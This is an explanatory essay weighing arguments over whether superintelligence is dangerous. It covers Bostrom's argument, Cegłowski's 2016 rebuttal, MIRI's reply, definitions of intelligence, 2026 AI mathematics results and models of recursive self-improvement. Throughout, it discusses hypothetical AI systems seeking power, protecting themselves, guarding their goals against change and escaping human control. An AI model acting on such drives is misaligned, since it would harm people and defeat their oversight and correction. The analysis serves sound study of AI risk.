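# The arguments for and against the claim that superintelligence is dangerous

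## The argument, and Cegłowski's case against it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from engineering to persuasion. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that building one would put humanity in serious danger, possibly of extinction. Others think the idea rests on mistakes about what intelligence is and what it can do. The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

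The case for danger has five steps:

1. Minds far more capable than human minds are possible.
2. AI may reach that level, perhaps quickly, since AI systems could take over the work of building better AI systems.
3. The goals of such a system need not be human goals.
4. Most goals make power useful, so the system would probably have reason to seek it.
5. It could take power before people found the fault and corrected it.

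In this argument, the danger comes from a capable system pursuing a goal that people get in the way of. The system doesn't have to hate people or be conscious. But the argument needs all five of its steps, so a reader who rejects any one of them can reject the conclusion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom joined these steps into one argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He reasons that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody could successfully oppose it. What it did with that lead would depend on its goals. He argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), and that a system which values only calculating the digits of pi would be technically much easier to build than one which values human welfare. He also argues that the same means are useful for very different final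 goals (instrumental convergence). Even the pi calculator would have reason to acquire matter and energy without limit and to remove threats to itself. People might be threats, and their bodies are made of atoms it could use. The philosopher Gregor Betz's map of the book's reasoning, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), has much the same structure. Claims about power, goals and instrumental convergence support the conclusion that a superintelligence would take over, and a separate line of argument supports the claim that superintelligence could arrive this century.

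Most parts of the argument are older than Bostrom's book. The second step goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Bostrom quotes. The fourth step owes most to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly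 counteract those tendencies.

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented the case to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep superintelligent systems from causing harm. A MIRI researcher, answering comments on *Technical AI Governance research at MIRI*, described the book as clearer than earlier statements of the case and aimed more at reaching newcomers than at making new arguments. The argument's structure has changed little since 2014, so Cegłowski's 2016 attack on Bostrom still addresses it.

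### Cegłowski's talk

On October 29, 2016, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski told a conference in Zagreb that he wanted to vaccinate his audience against this argument. He published the text on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016), with the subtitle "The Idea That Eats Smart People". People still pass it around; the website Boing Boing recommended it in 2026, in a post called *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*

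Cegłowski opens with the atomic bomb. Before the first test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the fireball could set the atmosphere on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei forced together can fuse into magnesium and an alpha particle, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts. If each reaction heated the surrounding air enough to start more of them, the fire would spread around the planet. The physicists decided they had a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the calculation because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood.

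The historical record is a little less clear-cut. The history blog Restricted Data dates the best-known written analysis, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, to 1946, the year after the test. The three physicists found that burning air would cool faster than the reaction could spread, even if nitrogen fused much more easily than anyone expected. But they still called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental foundation. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood settled the question in 1979, when they calculated that a runaway reaction would require oceans with twenty times their actual share of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

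It is also unclear how much risk the physicists would have accepted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit at three in a million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) says he and his colleagues estimated the probability itself at below three in 100,000, and calls the story apocryphal. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* infers that Compton probably did make the statement, since he never corrected the published account of it.

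*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* calls the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control the "Compton constant", after Compton. AI researchers would like to know this number but don't. Here the comparison with Los Alamos starts to work against Cegłowski, because the physicists there could calculate how much energy hot air gains and loses, and nobody has an equation like that for minds. Cegłowski himself says later in the talk that our understanding of the mind is where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. If he is right, nobody can calculate whether a superintelligence would be safe or would kill everyone, which is a reason for both sides to be less confident.

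Cegłowski then lists six premises that he says Bostrom's argument needs. Thinking minds exist, so thought is physically possible. The brain is a very complicated but ordinary configuration of matter that electronics could in principle emulate. The space of possible minds is large, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Computers can still become much smaller and faster. An artificial mind would run at the speed of electronics and could redesign itself. Finally, whatever its goals, an AI would try to improve itself.

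Cegłowski says that if you accept all this, "what you get is disaster". His example is a robot that researchers are training to tell jokes. While they are home for the weekend, the robot rewrites itself to be funnier. On Monday its first joke kills them, and eventually the rest of humanity dies too.

The robot is a deliberate caricature, but the six premises also leave out part of the argument. They cover only the first two of the five steps, whether a superintelligence is possible and how fast it might arrive. A person could accept all six and still expect no disaster, believing that the machine would be benevolent or that its makers would stop it in time. Bostrom argues for the missing steps separately, and Cegłowski mentions them only when he describes the conclusion. Cegłowski's last premise also overstates Bostrom's claim, which is that self-improvement is useful for a great many goals,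 not that every intelligent system will want it.

Cegłowski then distinguishes two ways to judge a strange but persuasive idea. Suppose people in funny robes, who live in a remote compound, come to the door and announce that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. Taking the inside view means judging the content of their arguments, including how they learned about the UFO and why they think it is coming. Taking the outside view means judging the claim by the track record of similar claims and of the people who make them. On that view, the robes and the compound are enough to dismiss the claim, however good the arguments sound. Cegłowski leans towards the outside view, partly because he knows he is easily persuaded, but he also offers eleven inside-view arguments.

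| Cegłowski's name for it | The argument in one line | Step it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wooly definitions | Nobody can define intelligence, so nobody knows whether it is a quantity that one can maximize. | 1 |
| Stephen Hawking's cat | Hawking could not talk an unwilling cat into a carrier, and an AI on a server would also have only words. | 5 |
| Einstein's cat | Even a physically strong genius would have to fall back on force, where intelligence helps little. | 5 |
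| Emus | Australian troops with machine guns set out to massacre emus in the 1930s, and the emus won. | 5 |
| Slavic pessimism | People cannot build a secure webcam, so they will not build flawless values into a mind that rewrites itself. | None (it attacks the proposed cure) |
| Complex motivations | Complex minds are likely to have complex motives, so a brilliant machine with one simple goal is implausible. | 3 |
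| Actual AI | AI succeeds by pouring data into simple networks, which leaves no place to tweak them recursively. | 2 |
| My roommate | The smartest person Cegłowski ever met lay around playing World of Warcraft. | 4 |
| Brain surgery | Minds are densely interconnected, so no single part can keep making the whole better at self-improvement. | 2 |
| Childhood | Intelligent creatures need years of contact with the world and with other people. | 2 |
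| Gilligan's Island | Ability belongs to whole civilizations, and a castaway genius cannot even build a boat. | 2 and 5 |

Cegłowski's case rests mostly on his objections to the second and fifth steps, the speed of self-improvement and the power of intelligence over people. His argument from Slavic pessimism, that engineers cannot get complicated systems right, is a good objection to anyone who promises to write perfect values into a machine at the first attempt. But it doesn't show that superintelligence is safe. If engineers cannot get complicated systems right, that is a reason to worry about one that would allow no second try.

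Cegłowski then gives eleven outside arguments, most of which criticize the believers for their grandiosity, their resemblance to a religious movement, and their taste for power. Those have no bearing on whether the five steps are true. Two others are about evidence: the alchemy comparison, and the charge that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the day. That last complaint was fair in 2016, and it belongs with the inside arguments because anyone can check whether it still holds.

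### MIRI's reply

MIRI answered on January 13, 2017, with *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, which goes through both sets of arguments one at a time. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* credits it to Matthew Graves, then a new staff writer, but MIRI's site now lists it under Matthew Gray, apparently the same person.

On method, Graves mainly argues that only the inside view can settle the dispute. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, he says, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. Getting the bet right required looking at the physics and engineering. For cases where experiments are too dangerous to run, he proposes judging an argument by whether it is more likely to succeed when its conclusion is true than when it is false. Personal attacks fail this test because they work equally well against a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and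 one who says that it is 5. Pointing out that a claim is unprecedented also fails. If the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, anyone taking the outside view would have dismissed him along with the cranks who made similar claims.

Graves has the better of this exchange on the question of truth. He concedes that looking crankish is some evidence against an idea, but holds that this evidence loses most of its force once someone has heard the arguments. That works if the listener can tell good arguments from bad ones, and Cegłowski doubts that he can. Graves also makes an outside argument of his own when he says that appearances favor his side and lists ten well-known researchers, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton.

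The reply ends more usefully, with a list of beliefs that Graves calls cruxes. If he gave up any one of them, he says, he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski:

- A system's values and its capabilities are independent, so it can grow in power without growing in benevolence.
- Other things being equal, more computational ability brings more power.
- Computational ability is useful for self-improvement, and the resulting feedback loop could double a system's abilities in a time closer to weeks than to years.
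- Companies have strong economic incentives to build autonomous agents that approximately maximize whatever objective they receive.
- Human empathy and restraint depend partly on special features of the brain, so a general problem solver without empathy would be easier to build than one with it.

The third belief is much stronger than anything in the five steps, which require only that AI might get far ahead of people before they could respond. The list also does not address whether people could notice and fix a faulty system. Graves does not present it as complete, and elsewhere in the reply he agrees with Cegłowski that nobody should count on getting everything right the first time. He wants research on systems with limited tasks and on corrigible systems, which accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for them. The fifth step no longer holds if that research succeeds.

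### Three conclusions that people confuse

Cegłowski and Graves talk past each other at several points because "superintelligence is dangerous" can mean three different things.

The claim that superintelligence is dangerous can mean that the risk is real enough to study. This requires only that nobody can confidently dismiss any of the five steps. The Los Alamos physicists treated atmospheric ignition as such a risk. They were right to check, even though some of them were joking about it minutes before the test and it turned out to be impossible.

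The claim can mean that catastrophe is likely. This requires the five steps to be probable when taken together, and writers differ on how likely they consider catastrophe to be. Cegłowski reports Bostrom as holding that an intelligence explosion is "both dangerous and inevitable" given some modest assumptions. Bostrom's own wording is weaker. He calls existential catastrophe a "plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence, spends much of the book on ways to avoid it, and warns in the preface that many of his points are probably wrong. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people let AI systems improve AI at full speed. Yudkowsky and Soares include no such qualification in their title.

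The claim that superintelligence is dangerous can also mean that the danger is near. Bostrom says explicitly that this is not part of his argument; in 2014 he thought it "somewhat likely" that superintelligence would come this century. Graves makes the same distinction in his reply to the argument from actual AI. He says that the networks of the day perhaps could not improve themselves, but that it can be important to start work on a problem that isn't imminent. His reply is sound, because even if Cegłowski described the AI of 2016 perfectly, that description bears mainly on when a superintelligence might arrive.

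Cegłowski's deepest complaint, separate from the three, is that talk of superintelligence distracts from more pressing problems, which he thinks are surveillance and some people's use of automated systems to exploit others. Near the end of the talk he returns to the bomb and imagines physicists so absorbed in whether the atmosphere will burn that they forget they are building nuclear weapons. Graves replies that attention to one danger of AI probably draws attention to the rest, and that work on the harder problem needs to start earlier. Neither offers evidence about where attention goes. This dispute is about priorities, and Cegłowski could be right about them even if all five steps were true.

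### What has changed since 2017

Both texts predate large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, so the two men had to argue about imagined machines. Cegłowski's example of where AI was heading was Google Home, a speaker that answers questions, and Graves's was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. There is now some evidence for one side or the other on much of what they disputed, and weighing it requires a rough idea of how developers build current systems.

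A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next word fragment in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. The model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text, so lower is better. The pretrained model can continue any document but has no particular tendency to be helpful, so developers usually train it next on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and the algorithm shifts the numbers to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score may come from human raters, from another model that imitates their judgments,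 or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers choose the text and the scoring, and the model's tendencies result from the training. No one writes a goal into the system by hand, in the way that Bostrom's simplest examples suggest.

An AI agent is a model of this kind connected to tools and run in a loop. A person gives it a task, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. The model writes a step, such as a command to run on a computer. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then writes the next step, and the loop continues until the task is done or someone stops it. Many copies of the same model can run at once and pass work to one another. An agent can send email, spend money, write software and hire people over the internet without having a body, which was Graves's answer to the argument from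 Hawking's cat.

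## Is intelligence one thing, and can it far exceed the human level?

The first of the five steps is the claim that minds far more capable than human minds are possible. Cegłowski accepts most of this when he lists Bostrom's premises, but partly retracts it in his argument from wooly definitions. He argues there that people use the word "intelligence" for several different abilities and can switch between them without noticing. He also argues that because nobody can define the word, nobody knows whether intelligence can keep increasing.

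### One word for several abilities

Cegłowski lists several things people mean by "general intelligence", including reasoning as humans do, designing AI, understanding human behavior, using language well and predicting the future correctly. Someone might call an AI extremely intelligent because it is extremely good at designing AI systems, then conclude that it can outwit us because extremely intelligent beings can outwit others. That conclusion follows only if skill at designing AI systems brings skill at handling people, and using the word "intelligent" for both hides this assumption. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon later criticized the step that concerns goals on similar grounds.

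Graves argues in MIRI's reply that the debate hardly changes if people stop saying "general intelligence". He is right that the argument works without the phrase. People can instead argue, without assuming anything about what intelligence is, that AI systems may become much better than any group of people at planning, scientific research, programming and persuasion, and that a system with those abilities and a reason to take power could probably take it.

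The restatement is harder to support because it turns one claim into four. Each ability needs its own evidence, and so does the claim that one system would have them all. For the latter, Graves points to human evolution. People are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, although our distant ancestors didn't need to build any of these and the brain has no separate module for marine engineering. Some abilities must therefore be useful far outside the problems that produced them. This is good evidence that one kind of mind has general abilities, but a machine might still acquire them one at a time. A system superb at AI research could also build whatever abilities it lacked, but that depends on the second step, self-improvement.

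Cegłowski also doubts that any sufficiently smart being can work out how a less smart one thinks, the way a fast computer can emulate a slow one. He is right to doubt it, since a brilliant person can have no idea what a cat will do next. In the restated argument, understanding people is one more ability to test. Language models are better placed to understand people than a person is to understand a cat, because they learn from an enormous amount of text that people have written about themselves.

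### Two attempts at a definition

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express this as a formula. The claim that nobody can define intelligence was therefore too strong even in 2016. In their framework, the agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

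To score an agent, Legg and Hutter combine its expected rewards across every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so some have to count for more than others:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, and E is the set of computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

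The weighting expresses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits these numbers but continues with 58, and they think an intelligent agent should do well when the simple answer is right. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shares their interest in performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Different weights can rank the same two agents differently. Legg and Hutter concede that their own weights depend on which basic computer runs the programs, because that affects program length, but they expect the effect on highly intelligent agents to be small.

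The formula gives sensible results in simple cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that tries actions and remembers which ones worked gets a higher score.

The definition also means that no agent can score above 1, because total reward never exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, since no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would fall on this scale. They wonder whether humans would even score high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialized for human senses.

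So intelligence has a maximum in at least one precise sense, and nothing suggests that people are close to it. But the score would be a poor warning of superhuman ability. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that it is hard to turn into a practical test, because a program can only approach the true value. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe than another also gets only 1/2^100 of the weight, so a system could become vastly better than people at some complicated activity while its score barely changed.

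In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks, given its starting knowledge and experience. He doesn't count skill itself, because developers can produce it at almost any single task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. If one student needs ten examples and another needs ten thousand to reach the same mark, the first is more intelligent by this definition. The definition implies a limit on intelligence, because no learner can extract more information from an example than it contains.

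Chollet's definition is useful for judging how a system will cope with something new, but less useful for judging how dangerous it is. Graves calculates that a doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years has about 100,000 consultations, the number Britain's National Health Service handles in about 3.6 hours. A machine trained on one year of those records would have the equivalent of 50,000 years of experience. If it learned less from each patient than a doctor does, Chollet would call it less intelligent, but it might still be the better doctor. Similarly, how an opponent acquired its skill matters little in a conflict, unless the situation is new to both sides.

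### What human test scores show

Intelligence tests measure something real in people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and concluded that all intellectual activity has something in common, which psychologists now call *g*. Legg and Hutter say that standard intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing, and that the scores are stable over time and predict academic success well.

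In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that the amounts of a true quantity add together, as lengths do, and that psychologists never established this for intelligence. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to a reference group, so someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. Brock compares IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which ones scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

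Brock is mainly criticizing people who talk about AI in amounts, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The objection works against claims like that, but the argument for danger mostly doesn't depend on them. It only requires knowing which side is better at a given task, just as we can know that diamond scratches topaz without knowing how many times harder it is. Many tasks also have natural units, such as hours taken or games won. Brock's objection does matter to the second step, because nobody can say that intelligence is accelerating without a unit of intelligence. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion therefore has to name something else that they can measure.

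The correlation among people's test scores is also weaker evidence about machines than it seems. It describes differences among people, whose brains all share the same basic design. Anything that improves the whole brain, such as better childhood nutrition, could raise every score. Deep Blue, which excelled only at chess, shows that machines need not follow this pattern. Language models come closer to it. Those that do well on one test usually do well on others, probably because more data and computation improve many abilities together. But a larger model could beat a smaller one at everything and still struggle with tasks people find easy.

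### Why the human level is probably not a limit

Cegłowski himself gives a good reason to doubt that people are near the limit. Anyone who met a cheetah before the industrial age, he says, might have thought that nothing could run faster. Evolution could not produce a motorcycle directly, but it produced people, who could. He sees no reason to assume that we are anywhere near the natural limit on intelligence, and says that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart. (Brock would ask what those numbers mean.)

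The human brain has constraints that a computer doesn't share. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data center can draw millions of times as much power. Bostrom notes that nerve signals travel at 120 meters per second at most, while light in a computer's optical links travels more than a million times faster. Slow signals limit how large a brain can be if its parts are to work together quickly.

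None of this proves that a larger or faster machine would think better. Elephants have much larger brains than people do. The physical comparison supports the weaker claim that human intelligence is the level one species reached under particular evolutionary pressures, and that it would be a coincidence if the laws of physics set the limit at the same level.

The argument from copying is stronger because it doesn't require any single machine to be smarter than the smartest person. Training an expert takes decades, and the expertise dies with its owner. Once developers have trained an AI system, they can run as many copies as their hardware allows, and an improvement to one can go to all the others. Graves imagines an Einstein on every server in a rack. Cegłowski uses Gilligan's Island to argue that real ability belongs to civilizations, not lone geniuses, and this supports Graves's point.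 If groups matter most, a machine that can be copied into a group overnight has an advantage even at the human level. Many copies of one model may share its blind spots, though, so a thousand copies are probably less useful than a thousand different experts.

The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the possibility argument on different grounds. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) says that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He is right that no one has a design for such a system. But developers have never had a design for most of what language models can do. They chose a training method and found out afterwards which abilities it produced. The lack of a design is therefore weaker evidence that superintelligence is impossible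 than it would be for a bridge. Newport may also be right that superintelligence needs many further inventions. That would affect when it arrives, but his essay gives no reason to think it can't be built.

### Trade-offs and problems that resist intelligence

The second half of the wooly-definitions argument is that human intelligence might be a trade-off. Cegłowski jokingly suggests that anything much smarter than a person might be paralyzed by despair or spend all its time in contemplation. Animals do face trade-offs, since a larger brain requires more food and a longer childhood. These demands explain why evolution stopped where it did, but they don't apply to a machine.

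Communication is a better candidate. People think much faster than they can speak, so they have to guess what others are thinking, and that may be how human social skill developed. Computers can exchange information almost as fast as they produce it, so a society of machines might never need to guess and might be bad at it. If so, a machine could not surpass people at everything just by being bigger and faster. It might still learn to predict people in another way, such as from their writing, as language models do.

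Some problems also have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe ends in a draw, however clever the players are. Graves admits in a footnote that all the computing power in the universe could not find a 2048-bit RSA key, a common kind of encryption key, by trying every possibility. In weather forecasting, small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless, so each further day of warning requires far more precise measurements. Critics of Bostrom have argued that human affairs are at least as hard to predict, and that a superintelligence would predict only a little further ahead than we can. Intelligence also cannot fully make up for missing information. If no patient has ever taken a drug, studying old records more closely will not reveal all its effects, so someone has to run the trial.

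These limits are a good argument against the idea that a machine could foresee everything, but a weaker one against the claim that machines could far surpass people, because the outcome of a contest depends on the gap between the two sides. Nobody can play chess better than perfectly, but even the best human players were far enough from perfect play for computers to surpass them by a wide margin. A limit on performance protects people only where they are already close to it, as they are in tic-tac-toe. People were plainly not close to the limit in scientific research, as developments in mathematics showed in 2026.

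### What AI could and could not do in 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote its results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on November 20.

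The same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the irregularities in how prime numbers thin out satisfy a precise constraint, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

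These results are strong evidence that the best unaided human mathematicians were not at the limit of what is possible, but they are less clear evidence of what a machine can do alone. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that, by Alpöge's account, he directed the search himself, starting with an easier case and then moving to one where he might be able to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Being able to find the proof also did not mean being able to explain it. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can tell at once whether a proof is correct,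 whereas no test of a political strategy is as quick or certain.

Four days after the Riemann proof, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test of 544 questions that most people find easy and models sometimes get wrong. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers gave every question six times to each of 18 models.

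The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning improved some abilities but barely improved others. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual questions.

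People and models also found different things hard. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. They found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest areas. Some of this difference arose because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. But it is still hard to reconcile with a single scale on which machines pass people at one point.

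The test does not prove that people are still ahead on easy questions. The researchers gave the original question in each family to four people, who worked without calculators or other aids, and kept only the families where at least three of the four got it right. Even after that selection, 90.8% of the individual answers were right, a lower score than the top models got on a single try over the full set. Nobody measured how consistent the people were. If their mistakes had been random at that rate, they would have got sixteen answers in a row right about 21% of the time, but people probably make the same mistakes repeatedly on some questions and none on others.

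### What the first step has to claim

The evidence is consistent with machines being far better than people at some tasks, about equal at others and worse at a few. That fits poorly with the usual definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to be greatly superior at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument for danger requires only that AI systems be much better than organized groups of people at the abilities that decide a conflict, chiefly research, programming, planning and persuasion. A system with those abilities could be dangerous even if it were very bad at other tasks, such as counting coffee mugs.

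A weakness in the system would help people only if it affected an ability that the system needs and cannot get elsewhere. Poor eyesight probably doesn't qualify, because a system can use other software or pay someone to look. Poor judgment about which plans are worth pursuing might qualify, and AI still trails good human researchers in that kind of judgment.

Unreliability might also limit the danger. A system that gets each step of a plan right 98% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only about 13% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. Such mistakes hardly matter in mathematics, because the proof checker catches them and the system can try again. They would matter much more in a secret plan against people, where a single visible mistake could reveal the plan.

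## Would self-improvement speed up or slow down?

The second step of the argument for danger relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which are then better at developing the next ones. Cegłowski argues that minds can't be improved this way. A neurosurgeon can't find the part of her brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the process until she is the best neurosurgeon who ever lived, because the parts of a brain are too interconnected. Cegłowski expects artificial minds to be much the same.

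He is right about the inside of a neural network. A language model's skill at programming depends on billions of numbers at once, and nobody can find the programming part and turn it up. But developers improve models by changing the training method, the data or the software around the model, training a new network, and keeping it if it does better than the old one. They can do this without knowing how the network works inside, and so could an AI system that took over their job. Mistakes also do less harm than they do in surgery, because developers can alter a thousand copies of a model and delete the ones that got worse.

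*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recursive improvement as a process that can involve AI agents, people, automated tests and computers together, not necessarily one AI rewriting itself. Whitfill and Wu (2025) give a small early example in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on a language model, found algorithms that cut language models' training time by 1%.

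This reply answers only part of Cegłowski's objection. A 1% saving is useful, but it doesn't make the next saving any easier to find, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a change to one component need not improve a system's general research ability. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that even when systems get better at making improvements, a few generations of such gains don't imply that progress will keep accelerating. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, though no system yet designs its own successor unaided. Whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

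### When each improvement speeds up the next

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. Let A be software efficiency, so that when A doubles, developers can train an equally capable model with half the computation. Let R be research effort. Then

dA/dt = c · A^(1−b) · R^k

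The left side is the speed at which software improves, and c is a constant. The exponent k measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort at a given moment. It is usually below 1, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = c · A^(−b) · R^k

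If b is positive, the growth rate falls as software gets better, unless research effort rises to compensate. Human researchers are in this position and need more and more effort to maintain the same percentage growth.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(k−b). Progress then accelerates if k is larger than b, that is, if r = k/b is above 1. This ratio, called the returns parameter, is roughly the number of times that software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

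Two cases with k = 1 show how much depends on r. At r = 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.59 times as much research as the one before. But the number of AI researchers has doubled in the meantime, so the work takes only 1.59/2, or 0.79, times as long. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 2.69 times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers need 1.35 times as long to do it. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go as follows:

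| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 9.5 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Fifth doubling | 4.8 months | 12 months | 39 months |
| All ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 4.4 years | 10 years | 53 years |

At r = 1.5, the doublings shorten so fast that A becomes infinite in less than five years. Nothing real can do that, so the equation must stop holding before then. It is useful for predicting whether the process speeds up or slows down at first, but poor at predicting where it ends.

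Ideas get harder to find in every column of the table, including the first. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that further improvements can take more work even while progress accelerates in calendar time, as long as the amount of work done rises faster. A critic who shows that ideas are getting harder to find has therefore shown only that b is positive, and would have to show that b is larger than k to rule out acceleration.

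### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes the most detailed philosophical case against rapid self-improvement. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that self-improvement would produce this accelerating growth.

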